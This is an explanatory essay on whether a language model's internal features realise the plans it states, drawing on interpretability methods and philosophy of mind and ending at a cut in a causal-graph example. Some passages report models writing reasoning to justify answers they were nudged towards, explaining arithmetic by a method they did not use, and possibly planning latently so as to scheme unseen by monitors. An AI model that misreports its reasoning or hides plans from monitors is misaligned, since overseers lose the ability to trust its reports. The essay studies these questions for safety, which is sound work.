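# What evidence shows that a model's internal features realise its stated plans

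## What it means for a feature to realise a stated plan

Large language models sometimes write out a plan before carrying it out. For example, a model may name the word a poem will rhyme on, or list the steps it will take before it edits a program file. Researchers can record the numbers a model computes while it runs and find patterns that appear whenever the model writes out a step and then carries it out. Such a pattern might be the plan itself, in the sense that it causes the planned behaviour, or it might only accompany that behaviour. Distinguishing these cases is a problem for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reconstruct the algorithms inside trained neural networks. Philosophers of mind earlier faced a similar problem about how thoughts relate to brain states.

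### How a transformer produces text

Most current language models are transformers, which work on tokens (words, fragments of words or special characters) and output them one at a time. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) asks models to finish a rhyming couplet whose first line is "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and gives "and hoped that dawn would end the night" as an example of a good second line.

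The model first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something and adds the result to the vector. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of its starting values and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Attention layers move information between positions in the text. For example, at the line break after "fright", an attention layer can bring in something about the word "fright". The other layers, MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), process each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every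 token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

A transformer has no separate store for plans, so any unwritten plan must be in its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer and position. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme word comes on average eight tokens after the line break. If the model has already chosen "night" when it writes "and", that choice is in the activations at positions it has already processed, and attention layers can use it later. But the model could write the same couplet without choosing "night" in advance. The word may score highest only at the last step, because it rhymes with "fright" and fits after "dawn would end the". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) call this second route improvisation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

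### What a feature is

Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a single neuron is unlikely to represent only "night". The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a direction across many neurons and keeps the directions nearly perpendicular to limit interference.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to pull these directions apart. As Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe the method, one saves activations from a finished model and trains a small second network on them. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector, for example one 32 times as wide:

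$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the network for using many entries of $z$ at once. Only a few entries are therefore active on any input, and many of them respond to something a person can name. Each entry is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is its direction in the model's activations. A transcoder is trained in nearly the same way. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that it reconstructs the output of an MLP, whereas the autoencoder reconstructs the residual stream. Because a transcoder stands in for a step of the computation, researchers can use it to trace which features raise or lower which others.

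Both tools are approximate. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the MLPs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, with a transcoder of 30 million features. The replacement does not reproduce the original exactly, and they report that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They treat the traces as hypotheses and check them by altering features in the original model. The features found also depend on the researcher's settings. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) discusses feature splitting, in which some settings yield more, finer features and others yield fewer, coarser ones, with no principled way to choose between them. Whether a researcher finds one "night" feature or six may therefore depend partly on how the autoencoder was set up.

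Researchers also use the word "feature" in two ways. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) defines features as properties of the input that a model represents, such as past tense. Lindsey and colleagues use the word for units inside the replacement network. Williams and colleagues distinguish the two with terms from philosophy, calling the internal unit the "vehicle" of a representation and what it stands for the "content". Here, "feature" means the vehicle, a direction or unit in a model's activations that researchers interpret as standing for one concept.

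A feature can represent the word "night" without being part of a plan to write "night". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) notes that the features it found for planned words seem simply to represent the word, in planning contexts and outside them. The same feature could be active while a model reads a weather forecast. Williams and colleagues illustrate the general point by noting that believing the house is on fire is very different from intending to set it on fire, though the proposition is the same. Whether a "night" feature belongs to a plan depends on where it is active and what it goes on to cause, and neither can be read off its label.

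### Stated plans and unstated ones

A stated plan is a model's description of what it will do. It may appear in the model's answer, in a reply to a question about itself, or in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call planning explicit when the model outputs its representations of the goal, and implicit when those representations are part of its hidden activations. Hanna and Ameisen call the implicit kind latent planning and set two conditions for it. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to produce that word (forward planning), and it must also shape the words that lead up to that word (backward planning).

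A model can follow a plan that it never states or that differs from the one it states. Maar and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer and the models then wrote reasoning that justified it. They take this to mean that the models were already working from the answer before they wrote the reasoning that supposedly led to it.

Written reasoning adds a further complication, because the stated plan becomes part of the model's input. Once a model has written "I will end on 'night'", its attention layers can pick out the word "night" at every later step. The sentence may then help cause the ending, whether or not the model had a plan before writing it. Later activations that encode "night" are also weak evidence of a plan, since they are to be expected in a text that already contains the word.

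### Four claims about one couplet

Suppose a model has read the line about fright, and announces that its second line will end on "night" and that the words before it will lead up to that ending. It then writes the line about dawn. Researchers find a feature at the line break that is active in runs like this one. They might mean any of four things when they report that they have found the plan:

1. The activation carries information about the plan. Someone who knew the activation could predict "night" better than someone who did not.
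2. The model uses that information. Change the activation, and the ending changes to match.
3. The internal states have the plan's structure. One state fixes the ending, the choice of the earlier words depends on that state, and a different first line would have led to a different ending in the way the plan implies.
4. Those states produce the statement. The model announces "night" because the state that will steer the line is a state for "night".

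A model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't use. For example, an attention layer may copy information about "fright" to the line break, where a probe (a small classifier trained on activations) can easily detect the rhyme. Yet at the end of the second line, the model may attend to "fright" directly instead of using the copy. The activation at the line break then predicts the rhyme without contributing to it. Ma and Rui report this situation for every model they tested except one. Jacqueline Harding proposed a criterion in 2023 that excludes such cases, because it counts an activation pattern as representing something only if the system uses the information to perform the task at hand. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to particular tasks makes claims about it less general. This objection is fair for representation in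 general, but it matters little here because a stated plan is already about a particular task.

The model may also use the information without having the plan it stated. Suppose researchers swap the activation at the line break for one taken from a poem that rhymes on "day", and the last word changes from "night" to "day". The rest of the line might stay the same, "and hoped that dawn would end the", which makes little sense with the new ending. The model uses the activation to choose the last word, but the stated plan also said that the earlier words would lead up to the ending, and nothing inside the model corresponds to that part. The activation is closer to a reminder of the rhyme. How often real models do more than this is in dispute. Hanna and Ameisen found no backward planning when Qwen-3 models completed couplets, whereas Maar and colleagues, using a different test, report it across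 23 models.

Suppose the model does have an internal state for "night" that fixes the line's ending, and its choice of "dawn" and "end" depends on that state. Its announcement that the line will end on "night" could still have another source. Human writing about poetry often advises finding the rhyme first and building the line towards it, and "night" is an easy guess after "fright". Researchers could test this by replacing the state with one for "light" before the model speaks. If the model still announced "night" but wrote a line ending on "light", that would show that the state affects the line but not the announcement. Without that test, the announcement would look accurate.

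A real case of this kind comes from arithmetic, though the model explained its method afterwards instead of stating a plan beforehand. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36+59, and it correctly answered 95. When asked how, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Their trace showed two parallel pathways, one estimating the sum at about 92 and the other calculating its last digit, 5, which combined to give 95. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, and learned to add by a different process.

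The claims do not form a strict hierarchy. A state for "night" could produce the announcement and then play no further part, with the line ending on "night" only because attention layers retrieved the word from the announcement. The statement would then depend on an internal state that does not carry out the plan.

### Realisation

Philosophers say that a concrete system "realises" an abstract description when it fits that description. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* considers a description that postulates certain states and specifies how likely each state is to lead to another, given a particular input. A system realises this description when its own states are related in the same pattern, as the movements of electrons in a pocket calculator realise an algorithm. Philosophers still disagree about the exact nature of realisation, as the Stanford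 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* notes, but the calculator example is enough to distinguish it from three other relations.

A feature can correlate with a plan, or even help cause the planned output, without realising the plan. A calculator's casing may warm slightly whenever it adds, but the warmth is not the algorithm. The battery is a cause of every answer, since no sum appears without it, but nothing in it corresponds to a digit or a carry. Similarly, a feature that registers "this text is a poem" may be needed for any rhyme at all, so switching it off may abolish "night" in the couplet even though the feature has nothing to do with "night" in particular. Realisation does not require identity, however. A second calculator with different circuitry can run the same algorithm, so the algorithm cannot be identical to the first calculator's circuitry. Two language models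 might likewise carry out one plan with different activations, in different layers or at different positions, so failing to find the first model's feature in the second does not show that the second lacks the plan.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) require a stricter match between a system and an abstract description of it. The description must fit what the system actually does, and deliberately changing the system must produce the result that the description gives for the corresponding change. This suggests that an internal state realises a stated plan when it plays the causal role that the statement attributes to the plan. The state must be in place before the behaviour it explains, changing it must alter that behaviour as a change of plan would, and its parts must depend on one another as the plan's parts do.

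Under this definition, information, use and structure all bear on whether a plan is realised. Why the model stated the plan is a separate question, since a model may contain a state that realises its stated plan but have stated the plan for unrelated reasons. Realisation can also be partial, as when a state determines the last word of a line but not the others. The definition does not settle whether a model has intentions in the full sense, which Williams and colleagues describe as highly controversial even for the most capable systems.

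### Relying on an announced intention

Suppose someone lets a model work on a company's files. The model's stated plan is to run the tests and delete the old files only if the tests pass. A monitoring tool shows that a feature labelled "run tests before deleting" is active, as it was in a hundred earlier runs that went well.

If the feature is only correlated with good behaviour, the hundred good runs are a reason to expect more good behaviour in similar conditions. The condition "only if they pass" matters when the tests fail, and they may not have failed in any of those runs. To rely on the condition, the user needs evidence that the deletion depends, inside the model, on the test results. Seeing the same feature in more successful runs does not provide that evidence.

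The source of a stated plan matters most to people who can see only the model's text, as is the case for nearly every user. They depend on such statements generally being produced by whatever will steer the model's behaviour, whereas someone with access to the activations could in principle study the plan directly. One accurate statement is weak evidence that this general link exists. Williams and colleagues note that early studies of self-knowledge in language models measured only whether self-reports were accurate, which leaves open whether a model has access to its own states or infers them from what it has learned about similar systems. Such an inference can be right for a long time and then fail when the model differs from the systems it learned about.

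Hanna and Ameisen study latent planning partly because a model that plans without putting the plan into words could scheme without alerting the people or programs that monitor it. But a monitor that treated every informative feature as a plan would raise false alarms. For example, a "delete" feature may be active because the model has just read an instruction not to delete anything.

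## Correlation and structure in the mind-body debates

For more than three centuries, philosophers have asked what follows when a mental event and a bodily event always occur together. Some of their disagreements have no counterpart in a language model, but much of the dispute was about evidence. They asked whether constant correlation between two things shows that one acts on the other or that they are really one thing, and whether a match in structure shows more than correlation does. A researcher who finds a feature that is active whenever a model plans has to answer the same questions.

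### Two clocks that always agree

In 1696 Leibniz asked a correspondent to imagine two clocks that keep perfect time with each other. He saw three possible explanations. The clocks might influence each other, a skilled workman might keep correcting them, or the clockmaker might have built both so accurately that they would stay in time without help.

Leibniz then replaced the clocks with the soul and the body. He rejected influence because he could not conceive of material particles passing from one to the other. He rejected the workman because God would then have to intervene in an ordinary natural process at every moment. He concluded that God had made soul and body so that each follows only its own laws but agrees with the other, just as if they interacted. This is a form of parallelism, the view that mental and physical processes occur together without interacting.

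All three explanations predict that the two clocks will agree perfectly, so hearing them strike noon together every day, even for a century, cannot help anyone choose between the explanations.

A "night" feature at the line break and the word "night" at the end of the couplet could agree for reasons similar to those that keep two clocks in time. The feature may help cause the word. The word "fright" in the prompt may cause both, as the workman drives both clocks. Or training may have produced two separate mechanisms, one that registers the rhyme at the line break and another that picks the last word, which agree because the same rhyming texts shaped both. With real clocks, it is easy to test these explanations by stopping one clock to see whether the other falters, or by removing the workman to see whether they drift apart. Leibniz could not run such a test on a soul and its body, but researchers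 can run one on a model by switching off a feature and letting the model continue.

In Part II, Proposition 7 of his *Ethics* (1677), Baruch Spinoza had already claimed that ideas have the same order and connection as things. His proof rests on an earlier axiom, that the idea of an effect depends on knowledge of its cause. If a spark causes a fire, the idea of the fire depends on the idea of the spark. Ideas therefore match things both individually and in how they are connected.

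Two series can match item for item even if the items in each are connected differently. Suppose each of three thoughts always occurs together with its own brain event. The first thought might lead to the second and the second to the third, while the first brain event causes the other two separately. To test Spinoza's claim, one would have to find out what depends on what in each series, and a record of which items occur together does not contain that information. In the couplet, likewise, a researcher might find features for "dawn", "end" and "night", each active at the right moment, without learning whether the choice of "dawn" depended on the choice of "night".

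Spinoza held that the thinking substance and the extended substance are one substance, conceived in two ways. He inferred from this, not from observation, that their order had to be the same. Karl Popper, in *The So Called Identity Theory*, regards Spinoza's view as the beginning of the modern theory that mental processes are physical processes. The twentieth-century identity theorists reasoned in the opposite direction, from an observed match to a single underlying process.

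### Brain processes with the structure of experience

Physiologists and psychologists in the late nineteenth century wanted to know which features of experience should show up in the brain. The German psychologist G. E. Müller, in *Zur Psychophysik der Gesichtsempfindungen* (1896), a study of visual sensations, set out five "psychophysical axioms" about how neural events relate to perception. The first was that a material process underlies every state of consciousness. Another was that more similar sensations go with more similar processes, and the reverse. If $d_E$ measures how different two colours look and $d_B$ how different the underlying brain processes are, the axiom implies that

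$$d_E(\text{orange},\text{red}) < d_E(\text{blue},\text{red}) \iff d_B(\text{orange},\text{red}) < d_B(\text{blue},\text{red}).$$

Nobody in 1896 could record these processes. Müller used the axioms to infer from what people see what their brains must be doing, so his conclusions could not also serve as evidence for the axioms. Researchers risk the same circularity when they use a model's description of its plan to decide which activations to look for, and then cite the activations they found as evidence for the description.

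The encyclopedia entry *Müller, Georg Elias* traces the theory of isomorphism, which Gestalt psychologists developed about twenty-five years later, to these axioms. Gestalt psychologists held that people perceive organised wholes, such as a melody or a figure against a background, rather than assembling them from separate sensations. In a history of the theory, Luchins reports that Kurt Koffka credited Max Wertheimer with first stating it and Wolfgang Köhler with working it out. In Koffka's version, characteristic aspects of the physiological processes are also characteristic aspects of the conscious ones. Köhler applied this to space. If a person sees one dot between two others, the process for the middle dot must lie between the other two in the way they affect one another, so seeing a square does not require a square patch of active tissue.

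Köhler also proposed a mechanism, electric fields spreading through the cortex, which made part of his view testable. In 1951 Karl Lashley and colleagues laid strips of gold foil on a monkey's visual cortex, which should have distorted any such fields, but the monkey could still recognise the patterns it had learned. The result counts against electric fields as the carrier of the structure, but some other process in the cortex could still have the structure Köhler described. A claim of structural match therefore has at least two parts, the structure and the medium that carries it, and an experiment may refute one without refuting the other.

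### The step from correlation to identity

In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), the psychologist and philosopher U. T. Place asked when two sets of observations are observations of the same event. He thought systematic correlation was plainly not enough. The tides follow the phases of the moon, but nobody takes a record of tidal levels to be a record of the moon. By contrast, physicists say that lightning is a motion of electric charges, even though people never see the charges however closely they look at a flash.

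Place locates the difference in what the theory explains. A discharge through the atmosphere produces the kind of light that leads an observer to report a flash, so the theory of the discharge explains the observation directly. The moon, by contrast, affects the person measuring the tide only through the sea. By the same standard, to show that consciousness is a brain process, scientists would have to show that brain processes account for what people report when they introspect.

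Place's standard requires more than correlation or causation. The moon is a cause of a tide gauge's reading, but it is not the tide. Similarly, a feature for "this text is a poem" could be a cause of the model's choice of "night" without being the plan to use that word. To meet Place's standard, researchers would have to trace how the state they call the plan leads to the ending, and also to the announcement if they use it as evidence of the plan.

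Place also warned against the "phenomenological fallacy". When a person reports a green after-image, nothing green has to exist in the brain or anywhere else. The person is having the sort of experience they normally have when looking at a green patch, and a physiologist can explain the report by finding the sort of process that normally occurs when they look at one. Similarly, an activation in a model can be a plan to rhyme with "fright" even if nothing in the model's activations rhymes with it.

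Place intended his argument for sensations and mental images. He thought that intending and wanting were dispositions to behave in certain ways, so he would not have looked for a brain process that is an intention. If a plan to end on "night" were only a tendency to end on "night", the model's output would be sufficient evidence of the plan. By that standard, which is looser than the definition of realisation given earlier, even a model that improvised the ending would count as having planned it.

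In his essay *The "Mental" and the "Physical"* (1967, first published in 1958), Herbert Feigl described the best correlational evidence he could conceive of. He imagined a device, the autocerebroscope, that shows a person a magnified picture of their own nerve currents while they attend to their growing anger. As the anger swells, so does the activity on the screen, and the two speed up and slow down together. Present-day decoding of intentions from brain scans crudely resembles this. Feigl treated such a match in structure as the empirical basis for saying that the feeling is the brain process. But he described the step from parallelism to identity as a matter of philosophical interpretation, which further readings from the device could not supply.

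Feigl said more about plans than Place did. In his example, he decides to attend a lecture, walks to his garage, starts the car and drives to the auditorium. An idea of the lecture, rather than the future lecture itself, guides these steps, and he has this idea before or while he acts. In physiological terms, one part of his brain affects another. The idea of the goal must therefore be present early enough and must affect the steps. These requirements are close to the two conditions Hanna and Ameisen set for latent planning.

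### What simplicity was meant to add

In *Sensations and Brain Processes*, J. J. C. Smart (1959) argued that anyone who describes sensations as correlates of brain processes has already granted that they are something extra, because "You cannot correlate something with itself". Detectives can correlate footprints with burglars because the two are different things. Smart proposed that sensations are identical to brain processes. As Thomas Polger notes in *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?*, Smart did not invent this theory, but defended it when behaviourism and the philosophy of ordinary language were dominant.

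Smart had to explain how people can report brain processes while knowing nothing about them. He answered that the reports leave open what kind of thing they describe. Someone who reports an orange after-image means roughly that something is going on in them like what goes on when they really see an orange. That something can be a brain process even if the person has never heard of brain processes, just as "someone is in the room" can be true of a doctor when the speaker has never heard of doctors. A model's announcement that it will end on "night" could likewise describe an activation without mentioning activations. Whether it does depends on what produced the announcement, which Smart's analysis of meaning cannot show.

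Identity theory, parallelism and epiphenomenalism all fitted the facts. In *Materialism Criticized*, Popper takes the essence of epiphenomenalism to be that mental processes exist but make no difference to any later physical process. T. H. Huxley compared them to a locomotive's steam whistle, which the engine sounds but which does nothing to drive the engine. An epiphenomenalist, a parallelist and an identity theorist watching Feigl's screen would each have predicted exactly what they saw. Popper makes this point in *A Critical Note on Parallelism*, suggesting that any evidence for identity also seems to support parallelism. He regards identity as a "degenerate case" of parallelism, as if the two clocks had turned out to be one.

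Smart agreed that no conceivable experiment could decide between materialism and epiphenomenalism. He thought evidence could decide a different question, whether sensations are processes in the brain, the heart or the liver, because the right sort of processes don't go on in the heart or liver. He compared epiphenomenalism to the view of the nineteenth-century naturalist Philip Gosse, who held that the Earth came into being about 4000 BC with its fossils and eroded cliffs already in place. No observation can refute Gosse, but his view leaves millions of facts about fossils unexplained. The dualist likewise has to accept a great many basic laws that link sensations to arrangements of billions of neurons. Feigl called sensations conceived in this way "nomological danglers", because they hang from the rest of science and explain nothing in it. Smart rejected them on grounds of simplicity.

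Smart admitted that his resistance to irreducible sensations was "largely a confession of faith". Feigl was more cautious about simplicity, calling it only one reason to prefer identity. He allowed that someone who accepts the structural match can consistently remain a dualist, though he saw no good grounds for such a duplication.

Like Smart's question about the heart and the brain, the question of which activations realise a model's plan can be tested by experiment. Researchers can distinguish a feature that steers the ending from one that merely accompanies it, because the two behave differently when altered. Smart appealed to simplicity only as a last resort, where no experiment could help. Simplicity is therefore a poor reason for taking a feature to be the plan when nobody has tried altering that feature. It also can't decide between two features that are active in the same runs, since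 identifying the plan with either one would be equally simple.

### States that fill a causal role

The early identity theorists expected each kind of sensation to be one kind of brain process. In 1967 Hilary Putnam objected that, because mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, the theorist would have to find a physical state that all of them are in when they hurt and that nothing else is ever in. If an octopus and a person can both be hungry while in different physical states, the theory fails for hunger. Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state, specified by its causes, its effects and how it interacts with other states.

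Jerry Fodor made the same point about the sciences in general in 1974. Economic laws about monetary exchange can hold even though people have paid with coins, banknotes, cheques and strings of shell beads. A physical description of everything that has served as money would be an endless list of items with nothing in common. Philosophers call this multiple realisability.

Functionalism changes how strongly a correlation between a feature and a plan counts as evidence. Suppose a model plans the endings of its couplets, and one feature carries the plan in 60 runs out of 100 while other features carry it in the rest. A researcher who looked for a perfect correlate would miss the plan, and a feature for "this text is a poem", active in all 100 runs, would look like the better candidate. On the functionalist view, neither figure is strong evidence, because what matters is what each state does when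 it is present.

David Lewis used the same idea of a causal role to defend identity. In *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966), he gave the example of a bicycle's combination lock. A lock is unlocked when it is in the state that typically results from setting the combination and that typically lets the lock open when someone pulls it. In a particular lock, that state is an alignment of slots, so in that lock, being unlocked is having the slots aligned. Lewis argued that we also pick out experiences by their typical causes and effects, and that if physical events have only physical explanations, the states with those causes and effects must be physical.

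This argument relies on causal facts, not on simplicity. Once someone has shown that the alignment does everything being unlocked is supposed to do, there is no further choice to make between calling it the unlocked state and saying it accompanies that state. Lewis and Putnam differed over whether pain is the role itself or the state that fills it, but on either view a researcher has to show that some state fills the role.

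Lewis later explained how to specify several roles at once. He imagined a detective who tells a story about three unnamed conspirators, X, Y and Z, and what each did to the others and to the victim. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard turn out to fit the whole story, they are X, Y and Z. One can write a plan for a couplet in the same form, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the unknown internal states:

1. Reading "fright" causes $x_1$.
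2. $x_1$ causes the line to end on "night".
3. $x_1$ causes $x_2$.
4. $x_2$ causes the model to choose "dawn" and "end" on the way.

A pair of states realises this plan only if all four sentences are true of it. An activation that fits only the first two partly realises the plan. The word "causes" is essential because if any relation could replace it, almost any system would contain states that fit, as Max Newman and later Putnam himself pointed out.

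### Intentions without strict laws

Like Lewis, Donald Davidson was a materialist, but he doubted that anyone would find a law connecting kinds of intention with kinds of brain state. In "Mental Events" (1970), he defended three claims that look inconsistent: mental events cause physical events and result from them; whenever one event causes another, a strict (exceptionless) law covers the pair; and no strict laws connect the mental with the physical. He reconciled them by holding that every particular mental event is also a physical event. The strict law covers the event under its physical description, which does not use words like "intends".

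He denied strict laws because of how people attribute intentions. Suppose someone heads for the station at half past six and says that he means to catch the six o'clock train. An observer has to decide whether he has misread the timetable, misspoken or changed his mind, and decides by asking which answer makes the best sense of everything else he believes and does. The demand that a person's attitudes make reasonable sense together has no counterpart in physics. A link between an intention and a type of brain state might therefore hold in every case so far and still be no law. (Daniel Dennett took a related view, that having an intention is largely a matter of being predictable by someone who attributes it.)

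If Davidson is right, researchers should expect exceptions to any rule such as "this feature is active whenever the model intends to run the tests first". An activation may still be the plan in a particular run, but other runs are less direct evidence about that run than they would be if there were a law. How much this matters for language models depends on what "plan" means. To say that a model intends to delete the files only if the tests pass, a researcher has to judge much else that it states and does. Much less judgement is needed to say that a state at the line break fixes the last word, and Davidson's argument gives little reason to doubt that researchers could find a reliable generalisation about such states.

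Davidson also described a case in which an intention-like state causes the right result in the wrong way. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that he loosens his hold. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused him to do so, but he did not let go intentionally. A "night" state could cause the announced ending in a similar way. If it made the word "night" more likely at every position, the model would produce the word as soon as the grammar allowed it, and the couplet might end as announced even though nothing had steered the line towards that ending. To rule this out, researchers would need to study how the state leads to the word, as well as whether the word appears.

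### A language with a hundred sentences

The most detailed account of how to distinguish two internal structures that produce the same behaviour came from the philosophy of language. Philosophers had written theories of meaning that derive the truth conditions of every sentence in a language from a small set of axioms. Ordinary speakers do not recognise these axioms when shown them, so it was unclear what could make one theory true of a speaker and another with the same consequences false.

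In 1981 Gareth Evans discussed a language small enough to examine completely. It has ten names, *a*, *b* and so on, and ten predicates, *F*, *G* and so on. Each sentence joins a predicate to a name, which gives a hundred sentences. Every sentence containing *a* is about John and every sentence containing *b* is about Harry. *F* means bald and *G* means happy, so *Fa* means that John is bald. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning* (2020), a philosopher's blog post on the debate, compares three theories of this language:

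| Theory | Contents | Number of axioms | Effect of losing one axiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | A separate meaning for each sentence | 100 | One sentence disappears |
| T2 | A referent for each name, a meaning for each predicate, and one rule for combining them | 21 | Ten sentences disappear, or all hundred if the loss is the combining rule |
| T3 | A referent for each name, and a meaning for each predicate that includes how it combines with names | 20 | Ten sentences disappear |

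Two hypothetical speakers, Ann and Ben, understand the same hundred sentences. Ann has learned a hundred separate rules, as in T1. Ben has about twenty internal states, one for each name and predicate, and works out each sentence from two of them. They give the same answers about every sentence, so a tester could go through the whole language many times without finding a difference.

Evans answered by looking at how each speaker gains and loses the ability. Suppose the community adds a new name, and both speakers hear it once, in the sentence that says its bearer is bald. Ben should now also understand the sentence that says its bearer is happy, and the other eight, while Ann will need nine more lessons to learn them. Now arrange the original hundred sentences in a grid, with a row for each name and a column for each predicate, and suppose each speaker suffers an injury. If Ben loses his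 state for *a*, he loses the whole row for *a* at once. If Ann loses ten sentences and her hundred rules fail independently, she is equally likely to lose any set of ten. Only twenty of the roughly 17 trillion possible sets form a complete row or column, so the chance that she loses one of those is about one in 870 billion.

Evans proposed that to know a theory of meaning tacitly is to have a set of dispositions, one for each expression that has its own axiom. On Wright's (1986) account of the proposal, a satisfactory theory must reflect the causal structure of the physical states that make up those dispositions. Martin Davies turned this into the mirror constraint. Where the theory uses one axiom to derive the meanings of several sentences, the speaker must have one state that is part of the causal explanation of how they understand all of those sentences. T2 and T3 satisfy the constraint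 for Ben with respect to names, and T1 does not.

Davies separated T2 from T3 by revision, the way a speaker's understanding changes after a correction. Suppose the community starts using every sentence to deny what that sentence used to assert, so that *Fa* now means that John is not bald. A speaker with a single combining rule can change that rule and understand all hundred sentences in the new way. A speaker with the rule built into each predicate would have to adjust ten states, and might for a while understand *F* in the new way and *G* in the old.

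### When damage misleads

Davies also found a case in which the pattern of loss gives the wrong answer. He imagined a speaker who, like Ann, has a separate entry for each sentence. The entries are stored in a ten-by-ten memory whose cells need two kinds of nutrient to survive. If the supply lines run along the rows and columns, a blocked line wipes out a whole row or column. The speaker then loses sentences in the pattern expected of Ben, although nothing in memory stands for *a* by itself. The calculation for Ann doesn't apply to this speaker because it assumes that separate entries fail independently.

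According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning*, Davies's diagnosis is that the supply lines are not sensitive to the information in the cells. Revision should reveal this. If we corrected one sentence to teach each speaker that *a* now names Harry, Ben would understand all ten sentences with *a* as being about Harry, while the speaker with the nutrient supply would correct one cell and leave the other nine as they were.

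The blog post's author doubts that this is a full solution, since someone might construct another nutrient story to imitate revision. A mechanism could rewrite the rest of a row whenever one cell changed. But to work out how a correction to the sentence about John's baldness should change the sentence about his happiness, it would have to separate the contributions of *a* and *F*, and the speaker would then have something close to a state for *a*. The revision test doesn't rule out every imitation, but a mechanism that passes it has to be more like the genuine one than a mechanism that passes only the test of loss.

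The nutrient case has a direct counterpart in neural networks. If researchers disable a whole layer and a model loses its ability to plan ten different endings, the ten may share a planning component, or they may share only that layer, as the memory cells shared a supply line. A more informative experiment would change what one state represents and check whether every behaviour that should depend on that state changes to match.

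Wright questioned whether any of this amounts to knowledge of meaning, since a match in causal structure might show sensitivity only to the form of the sentences. Alexander Miller, in *Tacit Knowledge* (1997), defends the mirror constraint and argues that Wright's own alternative presupposes it. Evans himself denied that the states are beliefs. A person who believes that a substance is poisonous can use that belief for countless purposes, such as avoiding the substance, keeping it from their family, or taking small doses to build up resistance. A rat that has learned to avoid the substance can only avoid it. Evans thought that tacit knowledge of a language is closer to the rat's condition, because the states serve only speaking and understanding. The blog post concludes that tacit knowledge is not a form of knowledge.

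Because of this isolation, Ben also cannot report his twenty states, even though they explain his understanding of every sentence. If asked how he understands *Fa*, he may give Ann's explanation. A language model could be in the same position. It might have a state for "night" that steers the whole line but is unavailable for any other task, including answering a question about how the line will end, so a correct answer would have to come from another source.

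Davies doubted that neural networks could strictly meet his conditions. A network can spread the information about *a* over many units whose activity also depends on the other words in the sentence, so no single state is common to all ten sentences. He thought descriptions of such networks in terms of tacit rules would be only approximately true. Céline Budding (2025) argues that large language models can meet the conditions, which she calls semantic description, syntactic structure and causal systematicity. Roughly, the first requires that the system's inputs and outputs can be described in terms of meaning, the second that the input states have some property that tracks part of that meaning and determines what they cause, and the third that a common process explains a common pattern in the outputs.

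If Budding is right, researchers can apply the mirror constraint to language models, and to plans as well as sentences. Suppose a model says once that it will run the tests and then delete the old files, and another time that it will run the tests and then publish the code. If the two plans share a step, one internal state should help explain the testing in both cases, and altering what that state represents should change the testing in both. If each plan has its own state for testing, the model resembles Ann, and success with the first plan would be no reason to expect it to run the tests under the second.

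## Writing down the stated plan so that it can be tested

To check whether a model's internal states match a plan, researchers first need to know the plan's parts and how they depend on each other. A sentence such as "I will run the tests first" leaves out much of this information. Researchers can supply it by rewriting the sentence as a causal graph, in which variables represent the plan's steps and conditions, arrows show which variables depend on which, and an equation for each step specifies the exact dependence. They can then use the graph to predict how the language model should behave when they intervene on it, and test whether those predictions are correct.

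### The key, the shed and the ladder

In an invented example, a language model controls a household robot, and its user asks for the ladder from the garden shed. Before the robot moves, the model writes: "I will fetch the key, open the shed and take the ladder; if the shed is already open, I will skip the key."

Five variables are enough to describe this plan. Each is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

- $G$: the model has the goal of getting the ladder.
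- $S$: the model has the information that the shed is already open.
- $K$: the model sends the robot for the key.
- $O$: the model has the robot open the shed.
- $L$: the model sends the robot in for the ladder.

With $\land$ for "and", $\lor$ for "or" and $\lnot$ for "not", the plan becomes:

$$K = G \land \lnot S \qquad O = G \land K \land \lnot S \qquad L = G \land (S \lor O)$$

The model sends for the key if it has the goal and the shed is not open. It opens the shed if it also has the key. It goes for the ladder once the shed is open, whoever opened it. In the graph, an arrow runs to each step from everything in that step's equation:

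```
              G
           /  |  \
          v   v   v
          K → O → L
          ^   ^   ^
           \  |  /
              S
```

$S$ has to be about the model's information, not the door itself, because a model that wrongly represents the shed as shut still follows its plan when it fetches the key.

The goal of taking the ladder needs its own variable, $G$, because the act of taking it comes last and so cannot cause the model to fetch the key. The model has the goal from the start, so the goal can be a cause of fetching the key.

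The equations do not fix the order of the steps, so the plan also needs the condition that $K$ comes before $O$ and $O$ before $L$. One step can come before another without the later step depending on it. If the model's stated plan had been to sweep the path and then take the ladder, the sweeping would come first, but the robot should still take the ladder if the broom were missing.

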